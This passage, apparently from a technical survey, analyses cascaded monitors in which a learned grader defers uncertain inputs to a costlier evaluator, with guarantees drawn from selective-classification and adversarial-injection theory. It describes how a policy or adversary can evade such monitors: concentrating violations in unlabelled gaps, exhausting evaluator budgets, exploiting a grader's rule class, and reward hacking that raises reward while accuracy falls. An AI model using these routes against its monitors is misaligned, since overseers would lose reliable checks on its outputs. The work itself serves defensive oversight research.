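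Using several reward models and deferring when they disagree doesn't solve this problem either. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that averaging over several reward models reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but didn't eliminate it, because all the models made similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement between judges contains no information about an error they all share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined verdicts of several evaluators eventually became less accurate at mathematics while its reward kept rising.

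### Recalibrating during training

An operator can respond to these changes by periodically pausing training, collecting outputs from the current policy, and having the evaluator label them. The binomial bound from SGR then applies to that version of the policy, as long as the policy stays fixed during the test.

The bound begins to weaken as soon as training resumes. A certified share of 1% could have grown to 2.7% if the policy has moved 0.01 nats since the last check, and to 8% if it has moved 0.1 nats. These are again worst cases, but they are a reason to schedule checks by how far the policy has moved rather than by the number of training steps.

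Repeated checks also need more labels. For twenty checks to have a combined failure probability of 5%, each would need 597 labels with no wrong approvals to certify a wrong-approval rate of at most 1%. That is about 12,000 evaluator calls in total, compared with the 21,363 that Xu and colleagues made in their largest training run. The labels must come from a random sample that includes accepted inputs, so the labels the cascade already collects for deferred inputs can't replace them.

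If a check fails, the operator can lower the uncertainty threshold so that the cascade defers more. This works for errors on unfamiliar outputs, but catching errors on familiar ones can require many more calls to the judge. Suppose wrongly approved outputs have an uncertainty u of 1.05 and most good ones have a u between 1.1 and 1.3. A threshold low enough to defer the bad outputs also defers most of the good ones, so the cascade avoids few judge calls.

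The alternative is to retrain the learned grader on the policy's recent outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this without new labels, by giving more weight to the training examples that the current policy would be most likely to produce. Repeating this at intervals improved both summaries and chatbot responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of reward-model and policy training in simulation. The policy exploited the reward model less from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the exploitation never disappeared.

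Occasional correct verdicts can also help, even if the flawed grader isn't repaired. Egashira and colleagues used the perfect grader for one step in every ten, which removed most of the damage in the runs where training had stalled. In the run that had collapsed, they needed it every second step. Even then, the flawed grader usually ended up approving nearly all wrong answers, because the policy had kept the habit that grader rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning.

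Xu and colleagues didn't retrain their reward model, but they suggest adding DeepSeek-R1's verdicts on uncertain pairs to its training data. The reward model would then learn about new kinds of response as the policy starts producing them. This would help much less with the apology problem, because the reward model is confident about those responses and so never defers them to the judge for labeling. Correcting such errors requires the judge's verdicts on a random sample of the outputs the reward model accepts.

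## Accepting only where every consistent rule agrees: guarantees for arbitrary inputs

The certificates described so far cover either one fixed batch or future inputs that resemble the calibration set. A policy that learns from the verdicts produces inputs of neither kind. An older line of work in learning theory replaces the assumption about inputs with one about the evaluator. It assumes that the operator can specify a class of rules that includes the evaluator's own, where each rule gives a verdict on every possible input. If all the rules in the class that match the labels collected so far agree on a new input, their verdict must be the evaluator's, regardless of who wrote the input.

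*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) turned this into a deferral rule called the consistent selective strategy. The learned grader keeps the version space, the set of candidate rules that agree with every label the evaluator has given. It accepts a new input only if all these rules give it the same verdict.

The grader's accepted verdicts are then never wrong, and the proof takes two lines:

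1. The evaluator's rule is in the class and agrees with its own labels, so it is in the version space.
2. If every rule in the version space gives x the same verdict, the evaluator's rule gives x that verdict too.

The proof holds however x was chosen, and the guarantee has no failure probability δ. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that no strategy with this guarantee can accept more inputs. If the grader defers x, two rules that fit all the labels disagree about x, and either could be the evaluator's. If the grader accepted x instead, its answer would be wrong under at least one of those rules.

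Accepting only where every consistent rule agrees differs from using a confidence threshold, because a grader can have low confidence in a verdict that every consistent rule gives. A common method for linear classifiers defers inputs close to the decision boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener improved this method by accepting the inputs close to the boundary on which every rule in the version space (the set of consistent rules) agreed.

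### Earlier learners that could answer "I don't know"

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) required a learned program to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and every "Yes" or "No" had to be correct. A program could meet this requirement by always answering "I don't know", so they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program give that answer on at most a small share of inputs.

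One example is a simplified tax rule for who counts as a dependent. A teacher breaks the rule into small steps, such as "under 19 or in college", and supplies labeled examples for one step at a time. For each step, the learner stores every formula that fits the labels. It answers only when the stored formulas agree, so it can decline to classify an unusual relative whom the examples didn't cover.

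*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, developed a related framework in which the learner must either predict accurately or return "I don't know". They designed it for settings such as reinforcement learning, where the learner's choices affect which examples it sees. *Reliable prediction*, an essay on AI alignment, discusses this kind of learning as a way to predict human answers where the predictions are reliable and collect training data elsewhere. A cascade does the same when it retrains its grader on deferred inputs.

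### A threshold on a line

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the evaluator flags everything above an unknown threshold t. The grader has labels for 99 inputs drawn uniformly at random. Let a be the highest input the evaluator passed and b the lowest it flagged. Every threshold between a and b fits the labels, so the grader passes inputs below a, flags inputs above b, and defers those in between.

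The nearest labelled input on each side of t is about 0.01 away on average, so the gap is about 0.02 wide. In 95% of samples it is narrower than about 0.047. The grader therefore defers about 2% of ordinary inputs. An adversary who knows a and b can choose every input from inside the gap, so the evaluator has to judge all of them, but the grader still makes no errors.

Other classes need far more labels. For a class of N rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that after m labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the grader defers at most this share of ordinary inputs:

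(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If the rules in a group disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of inputs, the whole group stays in the version space only if all m labelled inputs fall outside the region of disagreement. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2ᴺ such groups, so the union bound gives the result.

With N = 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, the operator needs about 13,900 labels to guarantee that the grader defers at most 5% of inputs. Ordinary learning, which allows the grader to be wrong on 5% of inputs, needs only about 200, because its requirement grows with ln N instead of N. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that some classes need a number of labels proportional to N, such as a class in which each rule flags a single input.

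### When every new input has to be deferred

Monitoring for rare violations resembles that example. Suppose the evaluator passes everything except inputs in one short interval, whose position and length are unknown, and none of the 99 labelled inputs is a violation. For any unlabelled input x, some interval contains x and is short enough to miss every labelled input. The rule that flags this interval fits the labels, and so does a rule that flags a different interval and passes x. The grader must therefore defer every unlabelled input. A million labelled inputs without a violation wouldn't change this, even if future inputs came from the same distribution.

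With one known violation, the grader can defer far fewer inputs. If the evaluator has flagged an input at 0.40, the interval must contain 0.40, so the grader can pass everything beyond the nearest clean input on each side. But if the class allows two intervals, the second could be anywhere, and the grader again has to defer nearly everything. A company has the same problem if it can't rule out a new kind of violation.

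Linear rules can fail in the same way. In a contrived worst case, El-Yaniv and Wiener placed inputs on two facing arcs, with the evaluator's dividing line between them. For any new point on an arc, some line fits all the existing labels but puts that point on the wrong side, so the grader defers every new point, however many labels it has. For inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, they proved that deferrals shrink towards zero as labels accumulate, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

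Activation probes have many dimensions. If a linear probe takes 4,096 numbers as input and has at most 4,096 training labels, then, barring coincidences in the data, some linear rule fits all the labels whichever verdict it gives on a new input. The consistent selective strategy would therefore defer every new input. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on only about 3,000 examples.

### Looking at the batch before deciding what to defer

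Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way out by allowing a small share of errors and letting the grader see a batch of unlabelled inputs before it chooses which to defer. They call this PQ learning. P is the distribution of the labelled inputs, and Q is the distribution of inputs in use, which can be anything. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a rule h to the labelled inputs.
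2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on every labelled input and disagrees with it on as many accepted inputs in the batch as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, defer every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and let h's verdicts stand on the rest.

Each round defers more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the accepted errors are at most a share ε of the batch. The evaluator's rule fits the labels, so if there were more errors, it would disagree with h on more than that share, and the search would have found it or a rule that disagreed even more. Like the proof for the consistent selective strategy, this argument holds with certainty for any batch.

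The limit on deferrals holds only with high probability, because it relies on the labelled inputs being a random sample of ordinary traffic. Rejectron never defers a labelled input, so if the sample is representative, it defers few ordinary inputs.

In the interval example, suppose h passes everything, ε is 10% and the batch has 1,000 inputs. In an ordinary batch, the gaps between neighbouring labelled inputs contain about 10 batch inputs on average, and the most crowded contains about 50. An interval that fits the labels must lie within one gap, so it can't contain more than 100 inputs, which is 10% of the batch. Rejectron therefore accepts the whole batch, whereas the consistent selective strategy would defer all of it. If a policy instead puts 200 of its outputs into one gap, an interval that fits the labels could cover them all and make h wrong on all 200, so Rejectron defers them. The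 policy could still put 100 outputs in the gap and have them all accepted, even if every one is a violation.

The grader needs the batch because an adversary can exploit any fixed choice of what to accept. In the interval example, a grader that accepts anything new has to accept inputs in some gap, and the adversary could fill the batch with inputs from that gap. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the problem by finding handwritten letters that a classifier got wrong and repeating them many times in the test set. Each letter may look normal on its own, but the number of copies is suspicious. A variant of Rejectron that needs no labels achieved high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and most of those it deferred were adversarial. In a second test, which mixed capitals with the lower-case letters used in training, it deferred mostly capitals.

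When ε is zero, Rejectron is the same as the consistent selective strategy for that batch. A larger ε lets the grader accept more inputs but allows errors up to a known maximum.

### What the guarantee costs

The number of labels required depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of verdicts. It is 2 for intervals and 4,097 for a linear rule with an adjustable threshold on 4,096 numbers. With n labelled inputs and a batch of n, Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

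ε* = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

Accepted errors then make up at most ε* of the batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron also defers at most ε* of ordinary inputs. If an adversary has altered 10% of the batch, Rejectron defers at most ε* plus 10% of the batch in total. The deferral bound has to allow for altered inputs because Rejectron may have to defer an entire batch if nothing in it is familiar.

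For ε* = 5%, intervals require about 25,000 labels and the linear rule about 90 million. These labels would cost about $300 and $1.1 million at GPT-6 Astra's price. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, any method needs on the order of d/ε² labels and equally many batch inputs to keep errors plus deferrals below ε. Halving ε then requires four times as many labels, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

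The guarantee is again weak when violations are rare. With a million labels for the interval class, ε* is 0.92%, so Rejectron could wrongly pass about 9,200 transcripts in a batch of a million, including all 1,000 violations. The operator can choose a lower ε, but the bound on deferrals rises in inverse proportion. Allowing at most 500 errors raises that bound to about 17%, and allowing only ten raises it above 100%, so it no longer limits deferrals.

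The guarantee does suit reinforcement learning, where a policy already produces its outputs in batches. An operator could wait for each full batch before computing rewards. Wrong approvals would then stay below ε in every batch, however much the policy had changed. An ordinary calibrated threshold can't guarantee this. Deferrals could still increase as the policy's outputs become less like the labelled ones.

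### A fixed price for each deferral

*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) returns to Chow's approach, in which each error adds 1 to the loss and each deferral adds a fixed amount, α. Its algorithm gives every input in the batch a probability of deferral, chosen to minimise the total loss under the worst rule in the version space. The calculation uses only the labels, the batch and the class, so the operator doesn't need to know how the traffic has changed.

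Suppose α = 0.05, so that an error counts as much as 20 deferrals. In the interval example, a consistent rule can contradict h in only one gap, so the worst-case number of errors is the largest number of accepted inputs in any gap. Lowering that maximum by one prevents one worst-case error but requires one more deferral in every gap at the maximum, which is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than 20 such gaps. If one gap contains 200 inputs and the others about 10 each, the algorithm defers most of the 200.

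Kalai and Kanade proved that the expected cost per input is at most

α · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

where TV(P, Q), the total variation distance, is the smallest share of inputs that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. With intervals and a million labels, the second term is 0.009%, about a hundredth of Rejectron's 0.92%. The bound is lower because it doesn't separately limit deferrals on ordinary inputs.

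The bound doesn't limit errors separately either. With α = 0.01 and a distance of 10%, the first term allows the equivalent of 1,000 errors per million inputs. In the worst case, the grader could reach that total by missing 1,000 violations.

If no input becomes more than k times as likely, the bound can be refined: the first term disappears and the second is multiplied by k. This helps with best-of-n selection, where k is n. For best-of-16, the limit in the same example is about 0.14%. Reinforcement learning has no such maximum, so the first term generally remains.

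### Whether the evaluator's rule is in the class

All of these guarantees assume that the evaluator's rule belongs to the class the grader searches. That is doubtful when the evaluator is a frontier model and the grader is a probe or a small network. Suppose the grader considers only single thresholds, but the evaluator flags inputs that score above 0.6 or between 0.20 and 0.21. If 99 labeled inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the second range. Every threshold that fits the labels then passes an input at 0.205, so the grader wrongly accepts it. A policy that found this range could get its outputs accepted every time.

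In the other 63% of samples, a flagged label falls in that range and no threshold fits all the labels, so the operator learns that the class is wrong. But a class that fits every label may still be wrong on unlabelled inputs.

A larger class is more likely to contain the evaluator's rule, but it also causes more deferrals. A network large enough to memorise its training set can usually fit either verdict on a new input, so the consistent selective strategy would defer nearly everything. The operator needs a class large enough to contain the evaluator's rule but small enough that the labels determine most verdicts. Nobody has shown that such a class exists for a language model that judges agent transcripts.

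Goldwasser and colleagues also studied the case where the best rule in the class disagrees with the evaluator on at most a fraction η of both the labelled traffic and the batch. They proved that no algorithm can then guarantee errors plus deferrals below the order of √η, and √η is 10% when η is 1%. The operator can measure η only on labelled traffic, but a policy that exploits the best rule's mistakes raises η in the batch.

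Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, showed that a grader can match the best rule in its class, even if no rule fits perfectly, by deferring on a region that shrinks as labels accumulate. On the cases it doesn't defer, the grader still disagrees with the evaluator wherever the best rule does.

The evaluator must also be deterministic, and language-model judges are not. Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with its own majority verdict 98.9% of the time, but even at that rate, all 99 labels would match the majority only about a third of the time. Suppose the evaluator normally flags inputs above 0.60, but it happens to pass one at 0.61 and correctly flags the next labelled input, at 0.62. The version space then contains only thresholds between 0.61 and 0.62, so the grader passes an input at 0.605 that the evaluator would normally flag.

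Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, identifies this as the main difficulty with noisy labels, because the learner can't tell when to update on a single label. She proves error guarantees for threshold rules with random label noise.

### Whether the search can be computed

The operator can check whether every consistent rule agrees on an input without listing the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new input to the labelled set, first as "pass" and then as "flag", and try to fit a rule each time. If both attempts succeed, the grader defers. For linear rules, each attempt is a quick test of whether a plane can separate the two groups. Checking a million transcripts would take two million fits.

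Rejectron needs only one fit per round, so at most 100 for a batch when ε is 1%. The operator builds a dataset from the labelled inputs, marked with h's verdicts, and the accepted batch inputs, marked with the opposite of h's verdicts. The operator gives each labelled input more weight than the whole batch combined. The rule that best fits this dataset is the c that Rejectron needs.

With neural networks, training may fail to find a conflicting rule even when one exists. Both methods accept an input when the search finds no such rule, so a failed search leads to wrong acceptances, not extra deferrals. Rejectron has an advantage over an ordinary ensemble because it deliberately looks for a rule that disagrees.

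Finding the best-fitting rule is computationally hard even for some simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker search is enough. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first takes the inputs that h passes and trains a classifier to separate the batch inputs from the labelled ones, with a heavy penalty for mistaking a labelled input for a batch input. It defers the inputs that the classifier identifies as batch inputs and repeats until the classifier can separate few more. It then does the same for the inputs that h flags. Ordinary classifiers can do the separating if the operator weights the two kinds of mistake differently.

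Kalai and Kanade also found that PQ learning can be harder than ordinary learning. Rules that flag a transcript only if it meets every condition on an unknown list are easy to learn in the ordinary setting. But an efficient PQ learner for these rules would also provide an efficient way to learn rules that flag a transcript if it meets every condition on at least one of several unknown lists. Whether this second kind of rule can be learned efficiently has been an open question since 1984.

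*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) obtains PQ learners by removing outliers, and its method also covers test inputs chosen by an adversary. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a less demanding task, in which the algorithm may reject a whole batch instead of deferring individual inputs, and proves that any PQ learner can be converted into an algorithm for this task. A company could use such a test each day to decide whether to rely on the learned grader or send the whole batch to the evaluator. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies selective prediction to imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, and lets the system stop when its environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

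## An adversary who inserts inputs into the stream

Rejectron needs a whole batch of inputs before it can decide which to defer, which is too late for a monitor that must stop an agent mid-task. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a grader that must accept or defer each input as it arrives. Ordinary inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others.

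Before the first round, the adversary chooses the ordinary distribution and picks the evaluator's rule from a class with VC dimension d. The grader knows the class but not the rule. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

1. The adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets the next ordinary input through.
2. The grader sees the input, without knowing where it came from, and passes, flags or defers it.
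3. The grader learns the evaluator's verdict.

An error is an accepted input on which the grader's verdict differs from the evaluator's. Errors count on all inputs, but deferrals count only on ordinary ones. The adversary can't falsify labels, because the evaluator applies the same rule to every input.

This way of counting suits a company that wants few evaluator calls for its ordinary users but is usually willing to make one when somebody attempts an attack. If every deferral carried a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, a grader that deferred half of its inputs would score badly even if every deferred input were an attack.

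### Why some deferrals have to be free

Suppose the evaluator flags every number above a threshold t, which the grader doesn't know and the adversary has chosen by a long series of coin flips. In every round, the adversary can insert the midpoint between the highest number passed so far and the lowest number flagged. Both verdicts are then equally likely, so the grader can only guess. Over a million rounds, a grader that deferred 200,000 inputs would be wrong on about 400,000 of the other 800,000. No algorithm can keep both its errors and its total deferrals low against this adversary. The example requires numbers with a million binary digits. With 32-bit numbers, the adversary would run out of midpoints after 32 rounds, although it could continue for longer with richer classes of rules.

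If deferrals on inserted inputs don't count, the grader can learn a threshold t with few deferrals. The consistent selective strategy makes no errors and defers only inputs that fall in the gap around t left by earlier inputs. Among n ordinary inputs, only the nearest one on each side of t can fall in the gap left by the others. The latest input is equally likely to be any of the n, so the grader defers it with probability at most 2/n. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gap, so they don't weaken this bound. Over a million ordinary inputs, the bounds add up to about 28 expected deferrals.

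But in the earlier example of one short interval with no known violation, that strategy still defers every new input. Goel and colleagues show that a grader can defer far fewer inputs by risking a few errors and learning from them. For rules made of intervals, the grader looks at the nearest labelled input on each side of the new one. If both have the same label, it gives the new input that label. Otherwise, it defers. With a single interval, it makes at most one error, because the first violation it wrongly passes reveals where the interval is. It defers fewer than 60 of a million ordinary inputs, by the same argument as for thresholds, applied to both ends of the interval.

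### Shattering probabilities

For other classes, the grader needs a general measure of its remaining uncertainty. The rules in the version space shatter a set of k inputs if together they produce every possible combination of verdicts on those inputs. The shattering probability ρₖ is the chance that they shatter k fresh ordinary inputs, so ρ₁ is the share of ordinary inputs on which the rules still disagree.

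In the interval example with 99 harmless labelled inputs, ρ₁ is 1, because for any new input, some consistent rule flags it. But ρ₂ is only about 2%, because a consistent interval can flag two new inputs only if both fall in the same gap between labelled ones. So ρ₁ is the same as it would be with no labels, while ρ₂ shows that the labels confine any violations to one narrow gap.

Now a new input arrives in a gap 0.02 wide. If the evaluator would pass it, ρ₂ stays near 2%. If the evaluator would flag it, the interval must lie in that gap, and ρ₂ falls to 0.02% or less. The grader can therefore pass the input, because an error would teach it a great deal about where the interval lies.

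Goel and colleagues' algorithm applies this idea to any class. It starts with k = d and works out what ρₖ would become under each verdict. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it defers. Otherwise it gives the verdict that leaves ρₖ higher, so an error cuts ρₖ to less than 60% of its value. Once ρₖ drops below T⁻ᵏ, the algorithm continues with k − 1. An ordinary input rarely causes a deferral, because both values can stay high only if the input often forms a shattered set with k others, and ρₖ₊₁ is already tiny when the algorithm reaches k.

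The expected totals over T rounds are at most d² ln T errors and 6d deferrals of ordinary inputs. With d = 10 and a million rounds, that is about 1,400 errors and 60 deferrals. These bounds assume that the grader knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, which it needs to compute the shattering probabilities.

### A weighted potential

Moving through the levels one at a time is wasteful, because the count of allowed errors starts again at each level. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, combine all the levels in one number, the weighted potential:

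Θ = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d

The operator chooses β. For each input, the grader computes what Θ would become under each verdict. It defers if both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, and otherwise gives the verdict with the higher value.

The error bound follows in a few lines. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ. It never falls below 1, because the evaluator's own rule always stays in the version space. Every error leaves at most three quarters of it. After M errors, (3/4)ᴹ(1 + β)ᵈ must still be at least 1, so

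M ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

To bound the number of deferrals, Blanchard and colleagues show that the two possible values of Θ add up to at most the current Θ plus an extra term, which measures how often the new input extends a shattered set. The grader defers only if this term exceeds Θ/2. For an ordinary input, the term averages at most Θ/β, because adding an input to a set moves the set up one level, where the weight is β times as large. By Markov's inequality, the grader defers an ordinary input with probability at most 2/β, so it defers at most 2T/β ordinary inputs on average.

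With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bounds are:

| β | Errors, at most | Expected deferrals of ordinary inputs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 320 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 640 | 0.02 |

The error bound holds for every possible sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary who watches the grader's decisions. The bound grows as d ln T, which settles a conjecture by Goel and colleagues. Their own bound grew with d².

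The bound is still too weak for some monitors. If 1,000 of a million inputs are violations, 480 errors could mean missing nearly half of them. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers, the bound is about 197,000 errors. The method also takes time exponential in d, and a company would have to know its ordinary traffic in great detail. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the shattering probabilities directly would take a number of samples that grows like T raised to a multiple of d.

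### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

A company could try to estimate the shattering probabilities from past traffic, but that traffic includes the adversary's inputs. Suppose the grader estimates ρ₁ as the share of past inputs whose verdict it couldn't determine without their own label. An adversary can push this estimate towards zero by inserting many copies of one input, because the verdict on each copy can be determined from the labels of the others. The grader would then appear certain about almost every input, even though the ordinary traffic hadn't changed.

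In 2023, Goel and colleagues found algorithms that work when the distribution is unknown, but only for classes with VC dimension 1 and for rectangular regions. The algorithms' errors and deferrals grew roughly as √T, compared with ln T when the distribution is known. In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved that growth of order √T is unavoidable, even with VC dimension 1.

The proof describes a stream in which the grader can't tell ordinary traffic from inserted inputs. The stream has a million rounds, split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws its inputs from its own collection of about 1,000 items, exactly one of which the evaluator would flag. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary traffic, and the adversary has inserted all the others. If the grader defers, the chance that the input was ordinary is one in 1,000. If it passes an unfamiliar item before the flagged one has appeared,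 the chance that it is wrong is about one in 1,000. Either choice therefore adds about a thousandth per round to the expected number of wrong passes and deferrals on ordinary inputs, for a total on the order of 1,000.

Only 1,000 of the million inputs in this stream are ordinary, so the result applies to a monitor under very heavy attack. It doesn't rule out better performance when inserted inputs are rare.

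*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extended the limit to unequal mixes of errors and deferrals. For any α between 0 and 1, some stream forces at least T^α/32 expected errors or at least T^(1−α)/2 expected deferrals of ordinary inputs. Over a million rounds, a grader that averages fewer than two such deferrals will average at least about 7,800 errors on some stream. With access to the distribution of ordinary inputs, about 50 errors would be enough for the same class. The paper also gave the first algorithm for every class with finite VC dimension, but its errors and deferrals grew as T^(3/4), well above the proven minimum.

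Blanchard and colleagues then closed this gap by replacing the probabilities in Θ with a weighted count of sets of past inputs. A set counts if every combination of labels for its inputs would have been consistent with the labels of the other inputs. The grader never divides this count by the length of the history, so copies can't dilute it. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, errors grow as T^α and deferrals as dT^(1−α). Choosing α to make the two equal gives √(dT) for both. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

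However, the constants are large. For a simpler version of the rule, with d = 10, a million ordinary inputs and β = 0.0032, the published formulas allow up to about 11,000 errors and 39,000 deferrals. The lower bound for the same case is only about three errors and deferrals combined. The two bounds grow in the same way, but a company would learn little from either about what to expect from a million transcripts.

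### Adversaries that react

The trade-off above assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes its inputs and their positions in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each insertion after seeing the earlier ordinary inputs and the grader's decisions. For example, someone who replays a published list of attack prompts is oblivious, while a user who rewrites a prompt after each refusal or a policy that learns from the verdicts is adaptive.

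It matters whether the adversary reacts to what it sees, because the argument for the deferral bound relies on reordering the inputs. In any history, only about 2d/β inputs would have been deferred by the simpler rule if they had arrived last. The ordinary inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the i-th ordinary input is one of those with probability at most about 2d/(βi). The argument fails if the adversary reacts to what it sees, because a different order would have led to different insertions.

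For adaptive adversaries, Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound with the same growth in T, up to logarithmic factors, for classes with an additional structural property that linear rules have. For linear rules on p numbers, the bound on deferrals is proportional to p⁵ · T^(1−α) · ln⁵ T. Even with p = 2 and a million rounds, p⁵ ln⁵ T is about 16 million, so the bound is informative only for far longer streams. It is an open question whether similar bounds hold for every class with finite VC dimension.

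When the ordinary distribution is known, the bounds of 480 errors and two deferrals hold even against adaptive adversaries. But if training changes a policy so much that none of its outputs follow the original distribution, none count as ordinary. The error bound still holds in that case, but the deferral bound no longer limits how many outputs are deferred.

### Errors that nobody reports

All of these algorithms receive information that a monitor lacks. In the basic model, the grader learns the evaluator's verdict after every round, which would require running the evaluator on every input. Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same results when the grader learns the verdict only in rounds where it gives its own. Their example is a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. Running the program later shows whether the guess was right.

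A monitor, by contrast, learns the evaluator's verdict only on the inputs it defers, so error bounds that rely on the grader learning from each error fail. In the interval example, the grader makes only one error because it receives feedback on that error. Without that feedback, the adversary can send the same violation any number of times. The consistent selective strategy avoids this problem, but it may defer nearly everything.

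### Running out of evaluator calls

A limit of two ordinary deferrals also doesn't limit the total cost of the evaluator, because the adversary can cause any number of other deferrals. Suppose a company can afford 250,000 evaluator calls a day and normally defers 200,000 of its million transcripts. If an adversary adds 100,000 transcripts that the grader defers, the total rises to 300,000 and 50,000 of them go unevaluated.

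If the evaluator picks deferred transcripts at random, about 33,000 of the unread ones belong to the company's ordinary traffic. Blocking everything unread would stop that work. Accepting the grader's verdicts instead would mean relying on the grader where it is least sure. If the grader is wrong on 20% of the unread transcripts, the company gets 10,000 disagreements on top of the 16,000 it had already accepted.

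At GPT-6 Astra's price, the extra 100,000 calls would cost $1,200, so a company might just pay for them. A human evaluator who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need almost 17,000 hours.

The budgets in the cascades described earlier don't solve this. Pona and colleagues certify a deferral rate for traffic that resembles the calibration set, so inserted inputs can push the actual rate above it. McKenzie and colleagues defer a fixed share of each batch, so they can't exceed the budget, but inserted inputs can displace uncertain ordinary ones. A limit per user account would protect other users, but it wouldn't help when one policy writes all the outputs.

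### Training the router to resist small changes

An adversary may also alter an input to change where the system sends it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, found that such changes can send inputs to less reliable models or overload a model the adversary has chosen. They studied systems in which a separate router learns which of a fixed set of models and human experts should handle each input.

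Their defence, SARD, trains the router to make the same choice for all inputs within a small distance of each training example. Finding the router with the lowest worst-case loss is computationally intractable, so SARD minimises a smoother loss that adds a penalty for how much the router's scores can change within that distance.

| Image classification accuracy (CIFAR-100) | Ordinary router | SARD |
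|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Altered to cause any wrong routing | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Altered to reach the weakest expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by nearly six points. On an object-detection task the drop was only half a point, and the score under attack was 39.0, compared with 9.7 for the ordinary router.

Montreuil and colleagues' main theorem is a consistency guarantee. It shows that, for a loss related to SARD's but harder to minimise, a router close to the lowest possible training loss is also close to the best possible worst-case routing, provided the main model is close to its own optimum and the available models are flexible enough. For SARD's own loss, the theorem compares the result with the minimum of the related loss, which is lower, so a gap can remain even after perfect training. The theorem doesn't limit the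 error rate for a finite sample or the number of deferrals.

The guarantee covers only small numerical changes and assumes they affect the router but not the experts' answers. These conditions may hold for slightly altered images. But a policy that rewrites a whole transcript can make much larger changes, and these can also affect the evaluator's verdict.

### Certificates that don't survive a cascade

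Some classifiers can certify that their verdict would stay the same for every input within a given distance of the current one. A natural way to combine them in a cascade is to return the first certified verdict, or the last model's verdict if none is certified. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every model's own certificate is true.

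Suppose inputs A and B lie within the certified distance of each other. The first model can't certify its verdict on A, so the cascade moves to the second model, which certifies "pass". The first model certifies "flag" on B, and the cascade stops there. Each certificate is correct for its own model, because the second model would also pass B and the first would also flag A. But the cascade passes A and flags B, even though it had certified that no input this close to A would get a different verdict.

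This happens often in practice. Mangal and colleagues tested existing cascades on two image benchmarks. For up to 88% of the images that a cascade classified correctly and certified, a nearby image received a different verdict. One cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 97% on the test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%.

Bounds on error rates are easier to combine than certificates of stability, and Jung and colleagues combined them for their cascade of judges. A certificate of stability has to cover which model gives the verdict as well as the verdict itself. For a cascade with a deferral threshold, it would have to show that no nearby input crosses the threshold and gets a different final verdict.

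Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote among all the models and can prove that its combined certificate is sound. But a vote needs every model's answer on every input, so a monitor that used one would have to run the expensive evaluator on all of its traffic.

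## Random deferral as an audit: learning when only deferred cases are labelled

A deployed cascade gets the evaluator's verdict only on the inputs it defers, so the company can't tell from its logs whether 0 or 16,000 of the day's 800,000 accepted verdicts were wrong.

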